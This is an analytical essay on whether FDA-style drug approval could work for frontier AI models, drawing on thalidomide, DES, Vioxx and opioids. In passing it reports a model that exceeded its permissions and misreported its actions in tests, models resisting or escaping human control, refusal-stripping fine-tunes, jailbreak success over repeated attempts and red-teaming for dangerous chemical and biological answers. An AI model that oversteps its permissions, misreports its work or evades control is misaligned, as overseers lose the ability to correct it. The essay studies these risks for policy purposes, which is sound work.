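# Why the risks of advanced AI are harder for regulators to specify and measure than the risks of drugs

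## What drug regulators require, and who wants the same for AI

In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a government agency has examined the evidence and approved it. In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lawyers, scientists and politicians have been proposing a similar check on artificial intelligence for about a decade, and in 2026 the White House briefly considered one. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an executive order on AI models that might create security weaknesses. He said such models would be released to the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

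Hassett was worried about hacking. In April, the AI company Anthropic had shown that its model Mythos could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and it had released the model only to a handful of partner companies. According to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, Hassett wanted officials and companies to make sure, before Mythos was released more widely, that it would not harm American businesses or government.

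The comparison with the FDA did not last long as policy. Görgen recounts in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) that the White House chief of staff reportedly played it down inside the administration. The order that Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary framework with no licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Görgen also objected to a leaked draft that assigned classified evaluations to the National Security Agency. The FDA, by contrast, is a civilian body that takes public comment on its rules and has to defend its decisions in court.

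In October 2026, on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also called for FDA-style approval of AI (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, Entrepreneur, 2026). He said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026) gives the fullest account of his remarks. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended. He liked it because developers would have to show that a system was safe enough, whereas now the public has to find out that it is dangerous. He did not want development to stop, and he compared regulation to a steering wheel more than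 to a brake.

Hassett and Hinton asked for the same procedure with different dangers in mind. Hassett was concerned about a particular kind of computer attack, and Hinton about systems that help build their own successors and might escape human control. A drug regulator would want to settle that difference first, because designing a test requires knowing what it is meant to detect.

The proposal is older than either statement. In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that criminal law and lawsuits for damages would not cope with the harms of complex algorithms, and that certain classes of them should need a federal agency's approval before anyone could distribute or sell them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, brought the idea to the Senate on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Marcus asked for "a safety review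 like we use [at] the FDA prior to widespread deployment", according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. He also wanted the new agency to monitor systems in real-world use and recall any that proved flawed.

Libertarian writers quickly opposed the idea, arguing that self-regulation, duties of care and liability in court can deal with the harms. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell reply that medicine already has those things alongside approval, so supporting them does not rule out approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they also complain that supporters have mostly applied the FDA comparison to AI through "vague metaphors". The comparison is useful only if one knows what the FDA requires companies to do.

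### How a drug reaches the market

Carpenter and Ezell use the term approval regulation for a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The US government already tests AI models, but testing alone isn't approval regulation. By May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had carried out 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had agreements with five large developers, Federal News Network reported. The center relied on these agreements and had no power to keep a model off the market. The FDA has that power over drugs, which changes how firms behave long before the agency decides anything. Firms run more trials than they otherwise would, because the agency usually wants stronger evidence than they would have settled for. They also have a reason not to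 mislead the FDA, since doing so would put their future applications at risk and drug companies earn more from new patented molecules than from old ones.

The firm first tests the drug on animals to find which doses are toxic and which organs they damage. In December 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on products for which companies can shorten or drop six-month toxicity tests in monkeys and rely more on computer models, lab-grown tissue and existing data from people, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration Updates for the Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026* (2026). Before the firm gives the drug to people, it has to register it with the FDA as an Investigational New Drug.

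The firm then tests the drug in people, in three phases. Phase I checks for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen volunteers who do not have the disease. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose, in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III is the most expensive and enrolls hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators base their final decision mostly on its results.

The large trials normally have a control group, meaning patients who get a placebo or an existing treatment instead of the new drug. Researchers assign patients to the groups at random, so that the groups differ in nothing important except the drug. Trials need this comparison because some patients would fall ill even without the drug. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 patients on a new drug show signs of liver trouble. Each case is an adverse event, the regulators' term for any harmful occurrence after someone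 takes a product, whether or not the product caused it. If 28 out of 1,000 patients on a placebo show the same signs, then 28 per 1,000 is the background rate, the frequency of the harm without the product, and the drug may have added nothing. If only three patients on the placebo show them, the drug probably caused most of the 30 cases.

Before the trial begins, the firm also has to specify its endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeds, such as survival after five years or the number of strokes. This stops the firm from measuring forty things and reporting only the one that happened to come out well. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, explains in its examination of the FDA comparison that FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on endpoints for the disease in question. Some outcomes take years to appear, so the agency sometimes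 accepts a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. A cancer trial might record whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients go into remission. But a drug can improve the surrogate and leave the patient no better off.

The firm submits the trial results, manufacturing data and much else in a large dossier called a new drug application. For decades the FDA expected two convincing studies. In 2026 its then commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that one would be the new default, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026). The agency approves a drug if it judges that, for these patients with this disease, the measured good outweighs the measured harm. Hassett's phrase is misleading because approval does not mean that a drug is safe in an absolute sense. The FDA approves chemotherapy that makes patients badly ill,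 because untreated cancer is worse, but it would refuse a headache pill with the same side effects. If the agency refuses approval, the firm may not sell the drug.

Regulators keep collecting evidence about a drug after they approve it, because a trial of a few thousand people can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. This post-market surveillance can be passive or active. Passive surveillance relies on reports from doctors, insurers and companies. In active surveillance, the FDA searches electronic health records for patterns of harm that a particular drug might have caused. The FDA can also change the drug's label, order further trials (often called Phase IV) or take the drug off the market.

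The AI Now Institute judges that the agency's ability to act falls sharply once a product is on sale, and the record on follow-up trials supports this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count by Moore and Furberg, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to study drugs approved in 2008 five years after approval. This is a concern for proposals to release AI models first and study them carefully afterwards, because drug companies fell short despite their long experience of regulation and an agency that can punish them.

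### How the law arrived there

At first, the United States let companies sell drugs without approval. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made it an offence to sell adulterated or mislabelled drugs, but the government had to find the bad product on the market and prove its case. In 1938, after a sulfanilamide medicine had poisoned more than a hundred people the year before, Congress required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of safety before sale. A company could still sell the drug if the agency raised no objection within a set time. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Companies now had to prove that a drug was safe, show in well-controlled studies that it worked, and wait for the FDA to approve it.

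Much American enforcement against AI still resembles drug regulation under the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act. According to the AI Now Institute, an agency typically opens an investigation after bad press, an outside audit, a whistle-blower's report or consumer complaints, often too late to do much for the people harmed. Those who have to discover the harm tend to have the least money to look for it.

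The history also has some bearing on whether regulators can act before they know how to measure risks. Drugs were poorly understood when the FDA began its work. The AI Now Institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that the agency's demands drove companies to produce much of what we now know about how medicines behave. Carpenter and Ezell give a more mixed account, in which the FDA borrowed as much as it led. Its idea of phased trials, for example, owed a good deal to cancer researchers at the National Cancer Institute. Either way, nobody had a finished science of drug testing in 1938, but regulators had a fairly clear idea of what they feared, which was that people who took a drug would get sick or die.

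### What has to be true for approval to work

Carpenter and Ezell's main contribution is a list of the conditions that drug approval depends on. People rarely notice these conditions because they mostly hold in medicine.

Drug regulation requires an identifiable product and identifiable firms. It focuses on the molecule even more than on the company that makes it. A tablet taken in Ohio contains the same substance as one taken in Texas, so the regulator can learn from patients' combined experiences. Lawmakers defined the product more precisely through categories such as the Investigational New Drug. Firms are identifiable because few can afford to develop drugs, and a company that wants a patent has to come forward and claim the molecule. One sponsor, not always the discoverer, prepares the dossier and is responsible for it.

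The most important condition for measuring risk is that regulators know which adverse events to look for and can detect them. In theory, a drug could go wrong in infinitely many ways, but Carpenter and Ezell say the number is "usually quite manageable" in practice. Their example is liver damage. The liver is likely to be harmed because it breaks down many drugs, and many only work once it has done so. Researchers have studied this damage for decades and know which blood tests to order. Injured liver cells leak a set of enzymes, and a pigment called bilirubin builds up when the liver cannot clear it. If the enzymes rise above three times the normal limit and bilirubin above twice the limit, with no other explanation, doctors treat it as a warning of severe injury. They also know what tends to follow, up to a transplant or death, and can roughly estimate the probability of each step.

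A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver therefore has a defined event to look for, a way to detect it, a background rate to compare it with and a fair idea of how severe it can be. The trials enrol many patients, so the event will often occur enough times for ordinary statistics to work. A subfield of cancer medicine does the same for heart damage. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators know where to look for most of the risk, though not that they foresee all of it.

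The other conditions concern what a regulator can see. Testing is hard to hide because trials need hospitals, outside statisticians and registered molecules. Development is also hard to hide, or at least hard to profit from in secret, because patients want their insurers to pay, and insurers pay for listed products that licensed doctors prescribe. Some products escape this oversight, such as food supplements and home-grown cannabis. The system also relies on supporting institutions that the FDA did not build by itself: a number of firms small enough to keep track of, a medical profession with its own standards, and courts that hear claims from injured patients.

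Some of these conditions exist partly because of the law. Trials, for example, are visible in part because the law makes companies register their drugs. The absence of one of these conditions today is therefore not enough reason to reject approval for AI. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit AI, partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are poorly understood, but they say they have not shown that it is impossible. Better tests or a different industry might make approval workable.

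### What people fear from frontier models

The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Carpenter and Ezell add that these models usually cost a great deal to develop, have both harmful and useful applications, and may pose risks to whole systems as well as to individual users. Being general-purpose sets them apart from drugs. A drug company tells the FDA which disease its product treats, and that determines what the trial tests, whereas the same frontier model may write software for one user and advise another on a tax return.

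In an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton divided the dangers of AI into two kinds. The first comes from people misusing AI, which he said accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. The second is that a very intelligent system might decide it doesn't need us. For regulation, it helps to widen the second category to include less dramatic failures, and to add a third for risks that fit neither.

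Mythos alarmed the White House because people could misuse it. An attacker might ask a model to find a vulnerability in a bank's software, or a would-be poisoner might ask it for help with a pathogen. The model does what its user wants, and the victims may never have used it. The amount of harm depends on the model's abilities, but also on how many people want to do such things, what else they could have used, and how well the targets defend themselves.

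In unintended action, the model does something its user does not want, such as exceeding its permissions, deceiving the people who run it or, in the extreme case, resisting their control. Before Hinton's interview, OpenAI had shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its permissions and in reporting what it had done, according to IT之家. Overstepping permissions in a test is still far from the catastrophe Hinton fears, and people disagree about how much such test results reveal about the risk of catastrophe.

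Diffuse harm consists of many small effects across a population, with no single event to investigate. 虎嗅网's account of the Hinton interview gives two possible examples. If AI takes over the routine coding and document work that junior staff used to do, companies may find in ten years that no one has learned to do senior work. Children who spend their time with an AI that always agrees with them may get less practice at arguing, negotiating and being refused. Neither harm would appear in the adverse event reports that doctors file about drugs. The people affected are often not users of the system. The AI Now Institute points out that an employer or insurer may choose a system whose decisions affect applicants, who sometimes cannot opt out.

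Liver damage from a drug happens to the person who took it, usually within the period covered by a trial or health records, and a blood test can detect it. A regulator with the FDA's powers over frontier models would need a comparable way to measure a cyberattack by a stranger, a system that oversteps its instructions, and a slow change in how people work or grow up. It would have to define each harm, estimate how often it happens without the model, and decide how much of it to accept in return for the benefits. How much of this can the available evidence establish, and can it do so before the model is released?

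## Drug harms that were hard to see

The harm from a drug can be hard for regulators to see. Thalidomide, diethylstilbestrol, rofecoxib and prescription opioids each hurt thousands of people, but only thalidomide comes close to the simple case in which a patient takes a pill and visibly falls ill. Researchers had to identify the harms of the other three by comparing groups of people, sometimes decades after the drug went on sale.

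### Thalidomide and an injury doctors could recognise

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, the drug was sold in 46 countries and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The best known malformation is phocomelia, in which the long bones of an arm or leg are short or missing and the hand or foot grows close to the trunk.

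Phocomelia was almost unheard of before thalidomide. Doctors at one hospital reported no cases among the well over 20,000 babies they delivered between 1951 and 1960, then four within a few months in 1961. When the normal rate is that close to zero, four cases are enough to show that something has changed. In the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke credits the discovery to the combination of a striking injury and an extremely low normal rate.

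Finding the cause took more work. One mother of a malformed baby told the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz that her hands and feet had tingled and felt weak while she was taking thalidomide. He investigated further and found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken the drug. That figure would mean little if nine in ten of all pregnant women had been taking it, so a comparison with other mothers was needed. In 1962, Weicker and colleagues reported that 34 of 50 mothers of malformed babies had used thalidomide, compared with 2 of 90 mothers in a control group.

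In Sydney the obstetrician William McBride started with babies exposed to thalidomide rather than with injured babies. In a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016), he reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of exposed babies and asked whether readers had seen anything similar. He later counted limb defects in 14 of 41 babies whose mothers had taken the drug early in pregnancy, compared with 52 of 21,485 other babies born in the same area. The rate was about 140 times as high among the exposed babies.

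The number of cases also differed between countries. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany none, according to an extract from Sydney University Press. Canada had more than 150, while the United States had almost none. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician who handled the American application, had not approved the drug. She was worried about reports of nerve damage in adults and possible effects in pregnancy.

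Even so, thalidomide stayed on sale for about four years. Two German doctors had described the new type of malformation in 1960, a year before anyone established the cause. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* partly blames the country's weak drug laws and poor communication between scientists and clinicians.

Part of the harm from thalidomide was never visible. Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg had the new malformation and that other malformations had not increased. The hospital with four cases of phocomelia noticed no rise in its overall rate of severe malformations, so an official who followed only the total could have missed the epidemic. Thalidomide also damaged hearts and kidneys, and doctors reported more miscarriages while it was in use. All of these also have other causes,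 so Vargesson doubts that anyone will ever know how many babies the drug affected.

### DES and the daughters of the patients

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The FDA allowed this use from 1947, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), and one advertisement recommended DES for every pregnancy. In 1953 William Dieckmann of the University of Chicago published a randomised trial in which DES did not prevent miscarriage. Doctors prescribed it less after that but did not stop.

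Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital diagnosed clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina in several girls and young women. The hospital had no earlier record of vaginal cancer in anyone under fifty. The gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and a colleague interviewed the patients' mothers, and one of them said she had taken a drug called DES while pregnant and asked whether it was connected. Without her question, the link would have been very hard to find, because the patients had never taken the drug and their mothers had taken it some twenty years earlier.

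Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. They reported it in April 1971 in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*. Seven of their eight patients came from their own hospital and one from elsewhere. For each patient, they found four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital as her within five days of her birth. They then asked the mothers of all forty women about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding, earlier miscarriages and breastfeeding.

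Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 control mothers had. Eight patients were enough because this split was so unlikely to arise by chance. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven of the forty mothers, and only eight of those choices consist entirely of patients' mothers. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the probability of this split would therefore be about one in 2.3 million (ignoring the matching by hospital and date).

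Besides chance, the difficult pregnancies themselves might have caused the cancer, since doctors prescribed DES to women who were bleeding or had miscarried before. But Sestili points out in *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* that some of the control mothers had also had bleeding and miscarriages, and their daughters were healthy. Herbst's team remained cautious about the size of the risk. They found only one case in the records of another Boston hospital, where 675 women had received DES. They nevertheless advised against giving DES to pregnant women, and the FDA issued the same warning later that year, 24 years after allowing this use.

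A registry then collected further cases, 91 by 1972 and about 700 by 2014. The cancer was a small part of the damage. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) combined three long-running studies with 4,653 exposed daughters and 1,927 unexposed women. About 0.1% of the exposed daughters developed the cancer, but 33.3% had been infertile (unable to conceive after trying for at least a year), compared with 15.5% of the unexposed women. Of those who had given birth, 53.3% of the exposed daughters had delivered a baby prematurely, compared with 17.8% of the unexposed women.

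Out of every thousand exposed daughters, about one got the rare cancer and nearly 180 were infertile because of the drug. A doctor treating one infertile woman had no reason to suspect a drug, because infertility is common. Researchers found the much more frequent harms only after the rare cancer led them to compare exposed daughters with unexposed women.

That comparison was possible because Dieckmann's trial, which had measured only what happened in pregnancy, kept files on which mothers had taken DES. From 1975 researchers used those files to trace 338 exposed and 298 unexposed daughters. Outside such studies the records were poor. Sestili gives an estimate of 500,000 to two million exposed women, whereas UChicago Medicine puts the American figure at 4.8 million. Doctors had varied the dose and duration, and Sestili lists more than seventy names of DES-type drugs they might have prescribed.

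### Rofecoxib and an increase in a common disease

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Its selling point was being gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, which assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to an older drug, naproxen. Claire Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Patients on rofecoxib had serious stomach and gut problems at less than half the rate of those on naproxen, 2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5. (A hundred patient-years is a hundred patients followed for one year, or fifty for two.) But over a median of nine months, 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. The journal's editors later said the article had left out three more heart attacks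 in the rofecoxib group.

The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group, so the higher rate of heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. To account for the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent roughly four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

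A second trial, APPROVe, settled the matter, although Merck ran it to find out whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. The trial assigned 2,586 patients to the drug or a placebo for three years. Robert Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 patients on rofecoxib had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar clotting event (1.50 events per 100 patient-years), compared with 26 on placebo (0.78 per 100 patient-years). Merck had already taken the drug off the market on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval and nearly four years after VIGOR appeared.

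No doctor could have noticed this in practice. Someone with a hundred patients on rofecoxib would have seen one or two such events in a year instead of about one, and all of them in people who might have had one anyway. A standard formula shows how many patients are needed to separate two rates r₁ and r₂ with an 80% chance of success at the usual level of significance:

patient-years per group ≈ 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

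At APPROVe's rates of 0.0150 and 0.0078 events per patient-year, each group needs about 3,400 patient-years of follow-up, close to the 3,059 and 3,327 that the trial had. If rofecoxib had raised the rate by a tenth instead of nearly doubling it, each group would have needed more than 200,000. Ordinary drug trials therefore cannot detect small increases in common harms, even though such increases can cause many injuries across millions of users.

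The evidence that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks also existed before anyone added it up. In December 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues published a pooled analysis of the drug's randomised trials in *The Lancet*. By the end of 2000 these trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was more than twice that in the comparison groups. A regulator that had required trial results to be pooled as they came in could have acted years earlier.

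In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, but they could not identify which patients these were. Based on the rates in the APPROVe trial, about half of the people who had a clotting event on rofecoxib would have had one without it, and examining a patient's heart cannot show whether the drug was responsible.

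### Opioids and people without a prescription

The trials of thalidomide's successors and of Vioxx included the kind of people at risk, the patients. Many victims of prescription opioids had not been prescribed the drugs, so trials did not cover them. The FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin in 1995, and sales of opioid painkillers in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2011 that deaths from overdoses of these drugs had risen almost as steeply. A trial can record whether a patient's back pain improves and whether the patient becomes addicted, but it does not track what happens to a son who finds the leftover pills and takes them.

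Aron Hall and colleagues showed in 2008 how large this group was. They compared toxicology results for all 295 people who died of accidental overdoses of prescription drugs in West Virginia in 2006 with the state's prescription records. Opioid painkillers had contributed to 275 of the deaths, but only 122 of those people had ever had a prescription for them. In 2019, Khan and colleagues used insurance records to match each of about 2,300 people who had overdosed without their own prescription to four controls, much as Herbst had done. They found that the odds of an overdose were nearly three times as high if a family member had received opioids.

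In 2017, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which the FDA had asked for advice the year before, recommended that the agency count harm to people other than the patient whenever it approves or reviews an opioid. The committee wanted the FDA to consider the patient's household, effects on the community such as crime and unemployment, the diversion of pills to other users, and the risk that people would move on to heroin and catch HIV or hepatitis from needles. It also asked the agency to consider the illegal market. That mattered because making a pill safer can also cause harm. Some users switched to heroin after the manufacturer made OxyContin harder to crush in 2010.

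This calculation is much broader than the FDA's usual weighing of a drug's risks and benefits to patients. The agency has the awkward job of weighing one person's pain relief against a stranger's overdose, and of predicting how users and dealers will respond to its decision.

### What AI lacks, and for how long

Only thalidomide's injury was plainly visible. In the other cases, researchers needed control groups, registries and background rates, which depended on advantages of medicine that are easy to overlook. Researchers had records of who took the drug, they knew or could learn which organs to watch, and the harm occurred in a human body.

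The shortage of AI records is mostly temporary. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log every exchange, which is far more detail than a pharmacy keeps, but regulators and outside researchers seldom see these logs. Carpenter and Ezell note that developers have incentives to limit what they share and that their documentation is inconsistent. A law could change both. Models that people download and run on their own computers are harder to track because no central log exists. After a bank is hacked, there may also be no equivalent of a toxicology result to show whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

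Even complete records on AI models would be harder to combine than the rofecoxib trials that Jüni pooled, which all tested the same drug. According to Carpenter and Ezell, developers and users can alter a model's risks by training it further or building it into other software, so it is unclear whether evidence about one version applies to the next. A regulator could require developers to keep some versions stable for study. But it could hardly follow a model for decades, as researchers followed people exposed to DES, if firms replaced each model within a year or two.

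The list of organs to watch also comes partly from experience, since each disaster added something to it. Nobody was checking the daughters of DES patients for cancer in 1950, and thalidomide is a large part of why regulators now ask whether a drug crosses the placenta. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) suggests that naming all the possible harms of a base model in advance may be intractable, but nobody managed that for drugs either. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that past harms include the worst that could happen. Drug regulators have made that mistake and recovered, because even thalidomide harmed a limited number of people and the birth defects stopped once the drug was gone. But if an AI system could cause a catastrophe on the scale that Hinton fears, regulators could not count on learning what to look for from a first disaster.

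Drugs act on the body, and a general-purpose model in principle has no equivalent limit on where it can do harm. A drug can hurt people only if somebody takes it, and it can then damage only so many organs. Opioids are a partial exception because their effects spread through families and illegal markets, but the people they killed still had a known chemical in their blood. A model's effects depend on the software it can reach, what its users want and how other people respond. It can also do harm before it goes on sale. A failed drug sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell put it, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

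The AI Now Institute argues that FDA methods carry over best to particular applications of AI. For a program that reads chest X-rays, for example, a regulator can count the tumours it misses in patients and compare the result with the known error rate among radiologists. Before testing a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to choose which injuries to count and in whom, whereas for drugs human biology largely determines both.

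## Theory: writing a drug-style trial protocol for an AI model

Before a drug company treats anyone in a trial, it writes a protocol that states what it will give to whom, what it will measure, what it will compare the results with and how many people it needs. For a new blood pressure tablet, the protocol might specify 10 milligrams of a named compound, once a day for six months, in adults with high blood pressure. It might name liver injury as the main safety endpoint and compare 1,500 people taking the drug with a group taking a placebo. Specialists could argue about the details, but they would know what each line meant.

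Suppose instead that a company plans to offer its frontier model to the public as a chatbot and to other firms as a component of their software, and a regulator asks for the same document.

### The product

The counterpart of the compound is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. The company can identify a set of weights exactly, but many people will use something other than the weights it tested.

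Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights. A law firm might do it to make the model better at reading contracts, and someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new numbers. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) asks which of these adaptations would count as products that need approval. If all of them do, the regulator has to review so many products that it will probably miss some dangerous ones. If only a few do, a dangerous adaptation may go unexamined because nobody classed it as new.

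Tools and other surrounding software, which programmers call scaffolding, change the product without changing the weights. A model that only writes text can explain how to transfer money, while the same model connected to a bank account can transfer it. Drug companies have a milder version of this problem. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) tells them to look for possible interactions with other drugs, but they can at least list what people with high blood pressure, for example, usually take. Programmers keep writing new tools for models, and each new set of tools can be combined with every version of a model. Three fine-tuned versions with four sets of tools make twelve products, and a good result for one does not establish a good result for the rest.

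A company that keeps its model on its own servers could fill in this line with something like "version 1.3, with web search, without access to email" and promise not to change the model during the trial. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download, alter and run them, and the company cannot get them back. A useful protocol would then have to cover the worst version that somebody could make at a plausible cost. Researchers are working on models that resist such changes, but Carpenter and Ezell treat their success as an open question. Some laws single out models by the computing power used to train them, but that does not settle which version to test.

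### The dose and the population

The law requires the FDA to judge whether a drug is "safe for use under the [labeled] conditions", not whether it is safe in every possible use. The label states the dose and the disease, and the trial tests roughly what the label will allow.

Engineers put similar limits on self-driving cars by assessing a car for certain road layouts, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. Work on frontier models is mostly upstream, where researchers ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, without reference to any particular application. A developer could write a label for a general-purpose model, but the AI Now Institute observes that the makers of such models are much less likely to make specific, testable claims.

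It is also unclear what a dose of a model would be, though the number of attempts is one candidate. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. If each attempt at a forbidden request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). Duration also matters, because a model that works alone for a week has more chances to do damage than one that answers a single question. The company can limit attempts and duration on its own servers, but not for people who have downloaded the weights.

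The trial population is even harder to define. The blood pressure trial enrols the people who will bear most of the risk. Suppose the company enrols 1,500 users of its model, and one of them uses it to defraud pensioners. All 1,500 participants could truthfully report that they came to no harm. Similarly, more than half of the people whose deaths in West Virginia involved opioid painkillers had never been prescribed them. With a model, the number of victims also has no fixed relation to the number of users, because a single intrusion into a hospital's network could affect thousands of patients. The population at risk from a public model may be nearly everyone, which would leave no unexposed group for comparison and no practical way to ask for everyone's consent.

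### The endpoint

Liver injury works well as an endpoint, even though it is hard to trace to a drug. According to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), no single finding proves that a drug caused the damage, not even a liver biopsy. Doctors have to rule out other causes, such as hepatitis, alcohol and other medicines. Severe cases are also rare. Most of the drugs that companies withdrew because of liver damage had led to death or a transplant in 1 in 10,000 patients or fewer, so a trial of a few thousand people would usually have no such case.

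The FDA handles this by counting a milder event, an unexplained rise in both a patient's liver enzymes and bilirubin. It calls these Hy's Law cases, after the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman. Roughly one in ten such patients dies or needs a transplant, and large studies in Spain and Sweden have confirmed the ratio. Among about 1,000 people who took dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, there were two Hy's Law cases. The United States did not approve the drug. It went on sale in Portugal, where a later study found fatal liver injuries.

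The company could define "loss of control" as any occasion on which the model carries on after an authorised person has told it to stop. That would include a harmless program that finishes copying a file before the command arrives, but it would leave out a model that had persuaded its operators never to give the command. Adding the word "deliberately" would require evidence about the model's aims, and there is no equivalent of a blood test for those. The company could instead define the endpoint as a state in which people can no longer regain control, which is closer to what Hinton fears, but nobody could run a trial that waited for that to happen.

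So the company needs a milder event to measure, such as a model exceeding its permissions in a test. It also needs to know how often that event leads to the severe one. Doctors know that about one in ten patients with the warning sign becomes severely ill because they have followed many patients from the sign to the outcome. Nobody has watched models go from exceeding their permissions to escaping human control for good. The proportion could be one in ten, one in a billion or zero, and a regulator can't work out which by counting the milder event.

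"Misuse" has been easier to turn into numbers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get Anthropic's models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In some experiments, they counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a particular keyword, such as the name of an ingredient. The keyword is a surrogate endpoint, standing in for the outcome people care about, which is injury. Checking for it is quick and anyone can repeat it, but an answer can contain the keyword without making injury more likely.

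### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that inspecting a model's output cannot settle most questions about misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only tell an employee that a deadline is close and that the details are attached. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never receives it. A model that could never write a phishing email would have to refuse to write any emails. They make a similar argument about biological weapons, since most questions an attacker would need to ask are ordinary questions about biology.

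Two groups of users in the trial could therefore have identical conversations with the model and cause very different amounts of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and reproducing memorised copyrighted text is also a problem in itself, so a tester could count such outputs. The list is short. It originally included sexual images of adults who had not consented, but they removed these after a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented.

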